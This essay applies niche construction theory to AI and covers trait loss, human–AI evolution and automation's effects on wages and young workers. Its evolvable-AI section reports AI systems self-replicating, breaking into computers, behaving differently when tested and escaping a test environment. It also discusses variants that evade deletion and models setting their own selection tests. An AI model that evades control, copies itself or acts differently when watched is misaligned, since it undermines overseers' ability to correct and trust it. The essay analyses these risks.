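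Human ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, which most mammals can make. The primates that lost it ate so much fruit that the broken gene did them no harm. The loss became a problem much later, when sailors between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries went months without fresh food and got scurvy. Ellers and colleagues think that compensated trait loss, in which a species loses a trait because a partner species provides the same function, is more common than biologists realise. The loss is hard to notice because it has no visible effect while the partner is there. Most of the cases they found were in fungi and invertebrates, but researchers have also studied some of those groups the most.

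Selection that had maintained a trait can weaken or disappear, which Lahti et al. (2009) call relaxed selection. Mutations that damage the trait then no longer reduce their carriers' survival or reproduction, and they can accumulate by chance. This is one of two ways an unused ability can disappear, and it is slow. If mutations disable one in 100,000 working copies of a gene each generation, half still work after about 69,000 generations.

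An ability can also be lost faster, when selection removes it instead of just failing to protect it. Many abilities use energy or materials, so an individual without an unneeded one can use those resources for something else. If having the ability reduces reproduction by 1%, individuals without it can go from 1% to 99% of a simple asexual population in about 900 generations.

Regaining a lost ability is usually harder than losing it because far more mutations can break a gene than can repair it. Suppose a change at any of 1,000 positions would stop a gene working. After one of those changes, repairing the gene usually requires a change back at the same position, which is at least a thousand times less likely than the original break. Meanwhile, other positions in the gene can change without doing further harm. Plants that take their food from other plants or from fungi can lose their photosynthesis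 genes this way, and one group lost 30 or more chloroplast genes within about five million years.

However, if a mutation has switched a gene off without destroying it, a single further change may switch it back on. An organism may also find a new partner. In an experiment with pea aphids, which rely on bacteria for nutrients, a second kind of bacterium took over from the one the aphids normally need. Ellers and colleagues doubt that slowly evolving species could find replacements quickly enough if many partners disappeared at once. Nearly all the cases in their survey involved dependence on a specific partner.

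### The wasps that still knew how to make fat

Parasitoids are insects whose larvae grow up in or on another insect and usually kill it. The larva eats its host's fat, so it has little need to make its own. In *Loss of lipid synthesis as an evolutionary consequence of a parasitic lifestyle*, Visser, Le Lann and colleagues (2010) fed sugar to adults of 24 species, nearly all parasitoids, for several days. Most insects turn surplus sugar into fat, but 18 of the 24 species gained none. The team then added data from earlier studies, for a total of 94 species, and found that the failure to gain fat had evolved alongside parasitism four separate times on the insect family tree. A few parasitoids that attacked many kinds of host did gain fat, and Visser and colleagues concluded that these species had regained an ability their ancestors had lost.

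Ellers and colleagues used these insects as a leading example of compensated trait loss and its reversal. Eleven years after the original study, Visser and different coauthors showed that at least one of the supposed reversals had another explanation.

*Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* (2021) describes experiments on the wasp *Leptopilina heterotoma*. Researchers raised sisters from 17 families on two species of fruit fly, one fatter than the other. They then fed the adult wasps honey mixed with water containing heavy hydrogen, which would show up in any fat the wasps made. Wasps raised on the lean flies made fat, while their sisters raised on the fat flies generally did not. To check that the flies' fat was responsible, rather than another difference between the species, the researchers made the fatter species lean by cutting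 the sugar in its food. Three of the four wasp populations they tested then gained fat. The wasps had kept the ability to make fat and switched it on when they needed it, rather than losing and regaining it.

Two genes essential for making fat also looked intact in four other parasitoids, including a fly and a beetle that had supposedly each lost the ability independently. In the same year, Ruther and colleagues reported that all 13 parasitoid species they tested made at least some fatty acids. Visser and several of her original coauthors replied in *Biological relevance unites, semantics divides* that the amounts were tiny. They maintained that fat reserves are what matter for survival and egg-laying, and that adults in 24 of 29 parasitoid lineages do not build them up. So most of these insects depend on their hosts for fat, but many probably still have the machinery for making it.

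The 2021 study also simulated how long an unused switch would last. Populations of 10,000 individuals started with a genetic switch that correctly turned fat production on or off, then lived for up to a million generations with plentiful fat. If they never needed the switch again, it decayed to chance accuracy. In populations that met variable conditions about once every 100 generations, accuracy dropped at first but eventually recovered to more than 90%. Even once every 1,000 generations was enough to keep it above 75% in the long run. The surviving switches had become harder for mutations to damage. These figures depend on the model's mutation rates and its very simple switch, but they suggest that even rare use can preserve an ability that would otherwise decay.

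### Are people mismatched to the modern world?

Some evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, argue that natural selection adapted human minds to hunting and gathering in small groups, and that technology has since changed the world too fast for genetic evolution to keep up. Laland and Brown think this mismatch is smaller than people claim. They accept that every species lags behind its environment to some extent, but argue that humans deliberately built cities to suit human bodies.

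A heated house is very different from the African savanna, but it keeps people at a temperature they are used to. This is counteractive niche construction, which reduces the need to adapt. When niche construction causes new problems, people can often solve them with more construction. Early cities exposed their inhabitants to measles, smallpox and typhoid, and people eventually responded with drains, clean water and vaccines. Where cultural responses fail, genes can change, as they did in response to milk drinking and malaria. Laland and Brown cite a review of 63 studies of natural selection in the wild, in which the median strength of selection would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans.

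Laland and Brown's main evidence that this works is population growth. The human population grew enormously after people left the way of life to which they were supposedly adapted, which would be odd if modern environments suited them badly. This is good evidence against a mismatch so severe that people could not survive or reproduce. It is much weaker evidence that they are well off, as the chickens show. Part of the argument is also out of date. Laland and Brown wrote in 2006 that societies with low birth rates had roughly stable populations, but South Korean women now have fewer than one child each on average, and China's population has been shrinking since 2022.

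They do allow for exceptions. People evolved to crave salt, fat and sugar when these were scarce, and now eat enough of them to become ill. People can also suffer for a long time before their environment "eventually" suits them. Cities, for example, remained deadly for centuries before most of them had proper sewers. But the core of the argument seems right. People try things, keep what suits them and abandon what doesn't, which is why cups, for example, fit human hands.

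That reasoning depends on the constructor having to live with the result, or at least having to please those who do. Laland and Brown say that construction usually brings immediate benefits to the constructor and to those who buy what it makes, but they accept that it has been devastating for some other species. Their example is logging in the forests of the golden lion tamarin, a small Brazilian monkey. Loggers get rich and people get wooden furniture, while the monkeys dwindle. Someone who finds a cup hard to hold can buy a different one, but a tamarin cannot make a logging company change its methods. So the argument that humans fit their environment because they built it gives no reason to expect a good fit for anyone living in one built by and for someone else.

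### What separated good outcomes from bad

A few famous cases cannot establish general laws, but comparing them helps show what mattered. One factor was how fast the environment changed relative to how fast the affected organisms could respond. Oxygen transformed the whole planet, but slowly enough that microbes had an enormous number of generations in which to evolve. Earthworms transform a patch of forest within a tree's lifetime. People can respond faster than microbes or trees by changing their behavior, which is why farmers could make cheese thousands of years before lactase persistence became common.

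Having alternatives helped organisms even when they adapted slowly or not at all. Microbes that could not tolerate oxygen survived in low-oxygen mud. If Evershed and colleagues are right about famine, milk became deadly to people without lactase mainly when there was little else to eat. Scurvy likewise struck sailors who ran out of fruit. In both cases, people had lived safely with the same genes as long as they had other food.

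Survival depended most on whether the constructor needed the recipient. Farmers protect wheat from weeds and drought because they want to eat it, while earthworms don't benefit when forest herbs survive. But a constructor needs a recipient only for particular purposes, and may care for it only as far as those purposes require. Farmers need chickens to grow quickly, and have bred birds whose fast growth harms their legs. The need can also end, as it did for most working horses once engines could do their work.

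## Whether AI systems count as niche constructors

Niche construction theory defines constructors as organisms, so a strict reading excludes AI systems, just as it excludes the engine that replaced the horse. But the theory already counts by-products, learned habits and changes that harm the constructor, and none of these depends on what the constructor is made of. Fish have to cope with a new lake whether beavers or engineers built the dam. AI systems are therefore worth assessing against the three criteria under a looser reading of "organism".

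### Applying the criteria

The first criterion is that the constructor significantly modifies environmental conditions. A single chatbot answer changes too little to count, but together AI systems produce enough text, code and recommendations to change what many people encounter every day. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) argues that AI may come to mediate the creation, transmission and selection of culture. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary of research from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says AI systems already influence people's choice of partner, career opportunities and access to education.

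The second criterion is that the modification changes selection on a recipient. Suppose an employer replaces a recruiter with a program that ranks applicants. If the program picks the people the recruiter would have picked, the applicants face the same selection as before. If it favours letters that other AI systems have polished, applicants who write their own will be picked less often. The amount of work AI does is therefore poor evidence that this criterion holds. One also needs to know how its choices differ from those people would have made.

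The third criterion is that a recipient population evolves in response, and the board game Go is a good test case. AI programs began beating the best professionals in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites a study by Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023), which found that human play then became better and more original. Players had adapted to stronger opponents without any genetic change. Whether this meets the criterion depends on how one defines selection and evolution in humans.

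### Four kinds of selection on humans

Biological selection on humans works through differences in who has children. AI may already affect this, for example through dating apps that choose which profiles to show. This changes gene frequencies only if the people it favours differ genetically from the rest, and the change is large only if the same genetic differences stay favoured for a very long time. Even with an advantage of more than 1% a generation, the lactase persistence allele took thousands of years to become common in Europe. Developers replace AI systems every few months, so it is hard to see which of the pressures these systems create would stay the same for that long.

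Selection can also act on practices, which spread when people copy them and disappear when people stop. This takes years or decades. Go players adopted new practices in only a few years because they could study the programs' games and each other's.

A single person also selects among habits by trying things and keeping what works, which can take anywhere from minutes to years. A programmer who finds that an AI system fixes bugs faster may soon stop fixing them by hand, even if no one else does. A habit learned this way ends with the person unless others copy it. In Chevin's model of birds in a warming climate, this kind of learning would count as plasticity.

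Finally, markets select among firms, while budgets, elections and wars select among institutions. A firm can fail within months, but replacing most of the firms in an industry usually takes years or decades, and some universities have lasted for centuries. Biologists generally assume that natural selection requires reproduction, and most firms don't reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. On that view, a population of firms can evolve this way as long as some firms outlast others.

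AI developers face this kind of selection too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the filing that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, submitted before selling shares to the public. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

These kinds of selection can work against each other. Managing a team of AI agents late into the night might help a firm survive, and the practice might spread among ambitious people even as it leaves them less time to have children. So when someone says AI will select for some trait, it matters which kind of selection they mean.

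### Possible effects on human genes

In a 2024 paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, considered how AI might change humans genetically. He summarises the paper for Live Science in *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He uses the domestication of dogs as a model. People began domesticating wolves without meaning to, by chasing away or killing the more reactive ones that hung around their camps. AI might change humans just as inadvertently.

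Brooks suggests that if AI stores more of what people now have to remember, people might evolve smaller brains with less memory. Smaller heads would make birth safer. He thinks social media has become a parasite on people's attention, and that if AI does too, selection might favour people who can ignore it. And if people form friendships and romances with AI, their descendants might become more solitary, or warier of anyone they meet through a screen.

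The brain-size argument is a case of compensated trait loss in which a smaller brain would also save energy and make birth safer. But food is plentiful in most places where people use AI heavily, and caesarean sections have made large heads much less dangerous, so both advantages are weaker than they used to be. Such a change would also be slow. *Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, points out that variants for small brains are probably rare and recessive, affecting only people with two copies, and that selection could need thousands of generations to make much difference. If people with two copies have 1% more children, a recessive variant takes about 5,000 generations to rise in frequency from 1% to 2%.

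According to SciTechDaily, Brooks concludes that AI's genetic effects are likely to be small compared with its immediate effects on people's lives and on cultural evolution. He calls predicting evolution even more precarious than predicting technology.

### Who is the constructor?

One could say that humanity is the constructor and AI is its tool, like a plough. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes an argument of this kind by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025), who compare large AI models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press. The models summarise and reorganise what people have already written, so on this account AI is large-scale cultural niche construction. The constructors would then have to live with what they build, and Laland and Brown's reasons for optimism would apply. But "humanity" includes both the people who build a translation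 system and the translators who lose work to it. Holding everyone responsible gives no particular person or group a duty to put anything right, and reversing a change would require many people to change their habits at once.

The company is arguably the niche constructor because it decides what to train, what to release and at what price, and it also profits. On this view, AI is more like logging in the tamarins' forest, where the people making the change are not the ones who have to adapt to it. This view also gives courts and regulators someone to hold responsible. A company can withdraw a product within hours, but if a rival sells something similar, customers will switch and the environment will stay the same. Reversing the change would then require companies to coordinate, or a rule that binds them all.

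An AI system is a better candidate for a niche constructor than a plough is. Laland distinguished organisms from the climate because organisms act on inherited or learned information. A trained model also acts on learned information, and it can show the same tendencies in millions of conversations, including tendencies that nobody at the company chose. The case for calling it a niche constructor gets stronger the more it does without instructions. But something can be a niche constructor without being responsible for its effects, as a beaver is, so a company that releases an AI system can't shift the blame onto it by pointing out that the system did the constructing.

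The distinction between a company and its AI system matters for reversing niche construction mainly if the system can keep running without the company. As long as the company controls every copy, it can retrain the system or switch it off, whereas no one can do either to a beaver's instincts. The company loses that option if copies run on computers it doesn't control. It therefore makes sense to treat a company and its AI system as one constructor for most purposes, but to separate them when asking which could stop the construction.

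### Domesticated or feral

The argument so far does not require AI to evolve. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels argue that it may soon do so. They discuss systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. This would require copies that differ from one another, pass on their differences, and do better or worse because of them.

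They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems get copied. Developers already do something like this when they generate many variants of a prompt or a model and keep the ones that score best. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses, and whatever is best at getting itself copied becomes common. The classic demonstration is Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved, which were programs about half the length of the original that had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

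Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario could turn into the ecosystem scenario. Farmers bred animals for milk or wool, which didn't affect farmers' control over them, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help a system evade control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds that any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose defenders delete 99% of the copies of a self-replicating program in each sweep, but only 90% of the copies of one rare variant. If that variant starts as one copy in a thousand and the survivors multiply between sweeps, it makes up half the population after three sweeps. The variant doesn't need to be intelligent, just as the rabies virus can manipulate animals' behaviour without having a brain.

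The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees about how close this is. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* that AI would be dangerous if it reproduced without human supervision, but that people currently breed it to be helpful and obedient. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code and that Müller and colleagues see as a step toward an ecosystem. The system uses an AI model to produce new versions of a coding agent, and tests each version on programming problems before adding it to an archive of possible parents. Boudry replies that people chose the problems, so this is still breeding. He also doubts that releasing models for anyone to modify amounts to natural selection, because thousands of users with different tastes are still breeders, like the farmers who produced medieval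 crop varieties. He adds that chess computers have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong. Developers can judge a complex system only by how it behaves, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers and copied themselves there. This copying did not result from evolution, but it could allow evolution to start. Because so much is at stake, they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

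Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by appearance and behaviour, without knowing any genetics. He thinks the deception seen in current models imitates human text and doesn't serve any interests of the model's own. He adds that excessive precaution also does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

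Boudry is right that people still do most of the selecting, and Müller and colleagues don't show that an ecosystem scenario has begun. But the comparison with domestic animals is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. Breeding can produce traits that no breeder wanted, such as the bad legs of fast-growing chickens. AI models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested and could behave differently as a result, whereas dogs don't limit their good behavior to times when a breeder is watching. Chess computers can only suggest chess moves.

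A commenter on Boudry's essay mentioned that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape is evidence that breeders can lose control of a system they have bred. But evolution would also require copies that persist, vary and compete.

Inspecting individual systems could settle some of the disagreement. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking a system for five properties: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its memories or code persist in later copies, whether it can modify them, whether something rewards some variants over others, and whether it has access to the outside world. A coding agent that saves notes for its next session has a little of this persistence but cannot start new copies of itself. In the Open Forum article *The evolution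 of AI* (2026), Brooks takes a broader view. He thinks AI already meets the basic conditions for evolution, since developers copy models, vary them and reuse the better ones, but he does not think this is yet evidence of a major evolutionary transition.

### How AI changes the environment of later AI

AI systems can also construct their successors' environment, even while people control which models are produced. Language models learn from text, some of which was written by older models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a niche-construction problem because the world a model learns to represent consists partly of what earlier models produced. In Lewontin's second equation, the models' past output helps determine dE/dt.

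Writing code is the other main way AI systems construct niches. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, call coding agents niche constructors because they reshape the codebases and training infrastructure that their successors depend on. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the amended registration statement for its share offering (2026) that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024.

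AI is also doing a growing share of the AI research that doesn't involve writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results on CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark fifteen months later. According to 金融界, AI once only completed single lines of code, but Claude now takes part in experiments, training data processing, model evaluation and safety audits.

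None of this means that research goes 45 times faster. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. One explanation is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If coding takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

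1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p at 40% and s at 45, that is only about 1.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at the company.

That bottleneck is also where people still act as breeders. Anthropic could remove it and speed up research by letting models review more of the code. But if models also wrote the tests used to decide which later models to keep, they would help set the selection criteria as well as supply the variants. People could still reject the result, as long as they could tell what was wrong with it.

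### When humans and AI would form one evolutionary unit

Some biologists have asked whether humans and AI could merge into something that evolves as a whole. The complex cells of plants and animals arose from a similar merger, when two microbes that once lived separately came to reproduce together. Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions. In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that growing dependence between humans and AI might lead to another. In the opening of their paper, which Bownds (2025) reproduces in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine an AI spread throughout society that never reproduces but learns from people and influences them in turn.

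Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that mutual dependence does not make humans and AI a single individual unless the combination itself reproduces, with some human–AI pairs leaving more descendants than others and those descendants resembling them. Today's language models accumulate changes through retraining, but they have no offspring, which Rainey describes as "persistence without descent". They therefore count only as niche constructors, because they alter the conditions people live in.

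Rainey describes two further possibilities. AI systems might reproduce and evolve on their own, then form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of complex cells did with each other. Or parents might pass AI systems on to their children. If every child received an AI derived from its parents' AIs, children would inherit AI along with genes, and selection could act on the two together. But people would still take decades to reproduce, so human genetic adaptation would still take thousands of years.

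Firms could reach that point sooner. Rainey notes that businesses compete and vary but don't ordinarily have offspring. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system, hire new people around it and get a second company much like the first. Markets would then favour the combinations of people and AI that spread best. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep employees according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

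He also warns that whoever starts a transition need not end up in charge. One of the two microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its genes, and humans could end up in a similar position. Hochberg is less worried, noting that many past transitions took away the parts' autonomy but produced stable and more complex forms of life. Neither says it will happen. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the Max Planck Institute's summary of the later paper, states that Rainey sets out conditions for recognising a transition and does not predict one.

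### Which claims need AI to evolve

A system that copies itself could do damage without evolving, as a computer worm does. The further claims that such systems would become selfish without anyone intending it, and that attempts to delete them would breed resistant ones, can be true only if the systems evolve. Rainey's partnership between humans and independent AI lineages also requires evolution. The worry that developers will breed deceptive models requires only that people select among models, which they already do.

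Most claims about how AI changes people's environment don't require AI to evolve. A model that nobody updated could still put translators out of work, fill the internet with text and leave programmers out of practice. Firms that used it could drive out firms that didn't. Even Brooks's genetic effects require only that AI stay around and keep affecting who has children. Gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over what they now contribute, doesn't require AI to evolve either. Both sides of the debate about evolvable AI support banning the release of self-replicating agents, but such a ban would not prevent any of these changes.

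## How AI changes the economic environment

Most adults live on their own or a relative's earnings from work, so employers' needs are a large part of the environment people adapt to. AI changes those needs by doing some of the work more cheaply. For example, a law firm might have AI summarise the documents that junior lawyers used to read. The partners can then handle the same cases with fewer juniors, so they start hiring two a year instead of five. Nobody loses a job, but students hear that firms are hiring less, and some choose another career. Ten years later, the firm has fewer experienced lawyers to promote.

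This chain can break at any point. Cheaper legal work might attract so many new clients that the firm needs more juniors than before, or the juniors might move on to harder work. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more entry-level work. A random half read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest read about tasks that require judgement. The first group rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring someone at 3.2 out of 5 on average, and the second group about half a point lower. Moving on to harder work may therefore give juniors only modest protection.

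### A model of work as tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines learn to do more. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks, some of which take a machine more computing power than others. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do a share Φ, which grows as machines improve. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another, just as a restaurant can't replace its waiters with more cooks.

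Output Y depends on capital K (machines, including computers), labour L and general productivity A. It also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When σ is 0.5, a value Korinek and Suh often use, their equations for output and the wage w become fairly simple:

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

w = Y²(1 − Φ)² / (A·L²)

Suppose that A and L are both 1, and K is 4:

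| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Automation raises wages at first because machines do some tasks in abundance, which makes the work that only people can do scarce and valuable. But as automation spreads, people crowd into fewer tasks. The wage peaks when machines can do about 55% of tasks, then falls even though output is still growing. At 80%, people are no longer scarcer than machines, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital. Beyond that point, the formulas above no longer apply, and output stays at A(K + L).

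More capital postpones the fall. If K were 9 instead of 4, the wage at 80% automation would be 3.24 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment. With the values in their simulations, and some tasks always left for people, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. This is a critical rate like the one in Chevin's model of birds, except that investment, rather than evolution, must keep pace. The 18% figure is only illustrative, since a fully automated economy in these simulations grows by 18% a year, which no country has sustained for long.

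In Korinek and Suh's simulations, when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases wages end up at a little over a third of their starting level. Wages also collapse after a sudden burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, but they start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

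In the basic model, workers can switch immediately to any remaining task, so nobody is unemployed or has to retrain. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in their skills, automation can leave a shrinking group of stars earning more and more while most people's work loses value.

### Work after general automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn once AI could do all valuable work. What he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which perhaps includes crafts and live performances. He proves that if computing power keeps growing, AI eventually does all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. People may keep doing some supplementary work because they do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

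In this economy, nobody pays a person more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. If replicating an hour of a translator's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $6 of output, the translator can earn at most $6 an hour. Wages don't fall to zero, but they stop growing with the economy. Labour's share of income is at most

H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work and Q is the computing power the economy has. Once Q is 99 times H, people earn at most 1% of all income. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Eight billion brains would then perform 8 × 10²⁷, while he puts the capacity of all today's computers at 10²¹, so that point looks very distant. But AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, and H would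 then be much smaller.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before there was any AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo compares wages with their level before AI, while the collapse is a fall from a later peak. In the table, the wage starts at 1, rises above 2.5 and returns to 1. Workers end up no worse off than they were without automation, but anyone who had planned around the peak wage would lose more than half of their pay.

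In Restrepo's model, whether total wages fall during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of computing power, total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but AI can't yet do the work, wages for a skill drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that requires it. The guarantee also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for the land and electricity it needs.

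### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew from about 8 million just after the Civil War to about 26 million by the late 1910s. It grew even as railways replaced stagecoaches and canal boats, partly because more goods had to be hauled to and from the stations. This resembles the first half of the table, where automating some tasks makes the rest more valuable. Then trucks and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing too, and by 1960 farms had only about 3 million horses and mules.

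Farmers kept a working horse only while its work was worth more than its feed. People's existence doesn't depend on employers in this way, so a fall in demand for their work would reduce their income rather than the size of the population. People also have several possible sources of income that horses lacked.

The most important difference between people and horses is that people can own part of what replaces them. But the richest tenth of American households hold close to 90% of the shares that households own, so most people would gain little this way unless governments changed the distribution. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. People can vote for such policies, but it is uncertain whether governments would keep listening to them if they no longer relied on taxes from work.

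People can also take up new tasks, as they did when they left farms for factories and offices. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that among Danish chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools, about 17% had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking what the AI wrote. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine small tasks that already existed. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, involves describing what one wants and judging the result, which people have always done. If AI can do all of these small tasks, combining them into a new job won't create work for people.

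Finally, customers may prefer a human. Korinek and Suh show that if society reserved enough jobs for people, perhaps including those of judges and priests, wages could keep growing even if AI could do everything. Restrepo doubts that this preference is always so strong, and asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if a much better AI were available at any hour. Preference did help horses, which people still keep mostly because they enjoy riding, racing and owning them. But the United States had only about 6.7 million horses in 2023, a quarter of the peak number.

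So the comparison is a poor guide for people who own capital or whose government shares the gains, but a better one for people who have only their labour to sell, because new tasks and a preference for human service provide work only as long as someone wants to pay for it.

### Evidence on young workers

Economists have found the clearest changes among people starting their careers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of young Americans had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Their updated study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), uses payroll records up to June 2026 from a fixed set of firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

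Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if employment there had also grown by 10%. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Workers over 25 show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%.

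The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, is smaller in national surveys, and partly continues trends that began before ChatGPT. Higher interest rates also discouraged hiring after 2022, but they point out in their summary of the new results that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

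Government data show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper, Tucker (2026) finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries most exposed to AI. Monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) find that employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers, and conclude that the effect on overall unemployment was slight.

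The best causal evidence comes from a natural experiment. In January 2023, GitHub, which sells software for storing and reviewing code, began selling companies an AI coding assistant called Copilot. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 firms that already used GitHub. Each firm had an upcoming contract review that had been scheduled before Copilot went on sale. Adopting Copilot was easier at a review because the lawyers, security staff and buyers were meeting anyway. The review dates therefore worked a bit like a lottery, giving some firms an earlier push to adopt for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

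A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Since the review had changed the decision of only about one firm in five, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that it was a 29% drop, from about 55 technical hires per quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady and layoffs didn't increase.

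The method assumes that the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. Reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, which supports that assumption. Dillon works for Microsoft, but a finding that Copilot leads customers to hire fewer juniors is unlikely to help sell it.

### Why the studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard reach a different conclusion about Denmark. Their study, first circulated in 2025, combines a survey of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations with official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compare chatbot users with similar non-users, find no effect on earnings or hours, and can rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations did fall, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use didn't drive the decline.

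Some of these findings conflict less than they appear to. The 29% cut in technical hiring amounts to less than 0.2% of an average firm's workforce per quarter, which would hardly show up in total employment. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because the firms that later bought Copilot had expanded unusually fast in 2021. In Raymond and Dillon's data, a simple before-and-after comparison with other firms makes Copilot appear to have cut hiring by 10% and raised technical employment by nearly 7%. They estimate that a wider downturn explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

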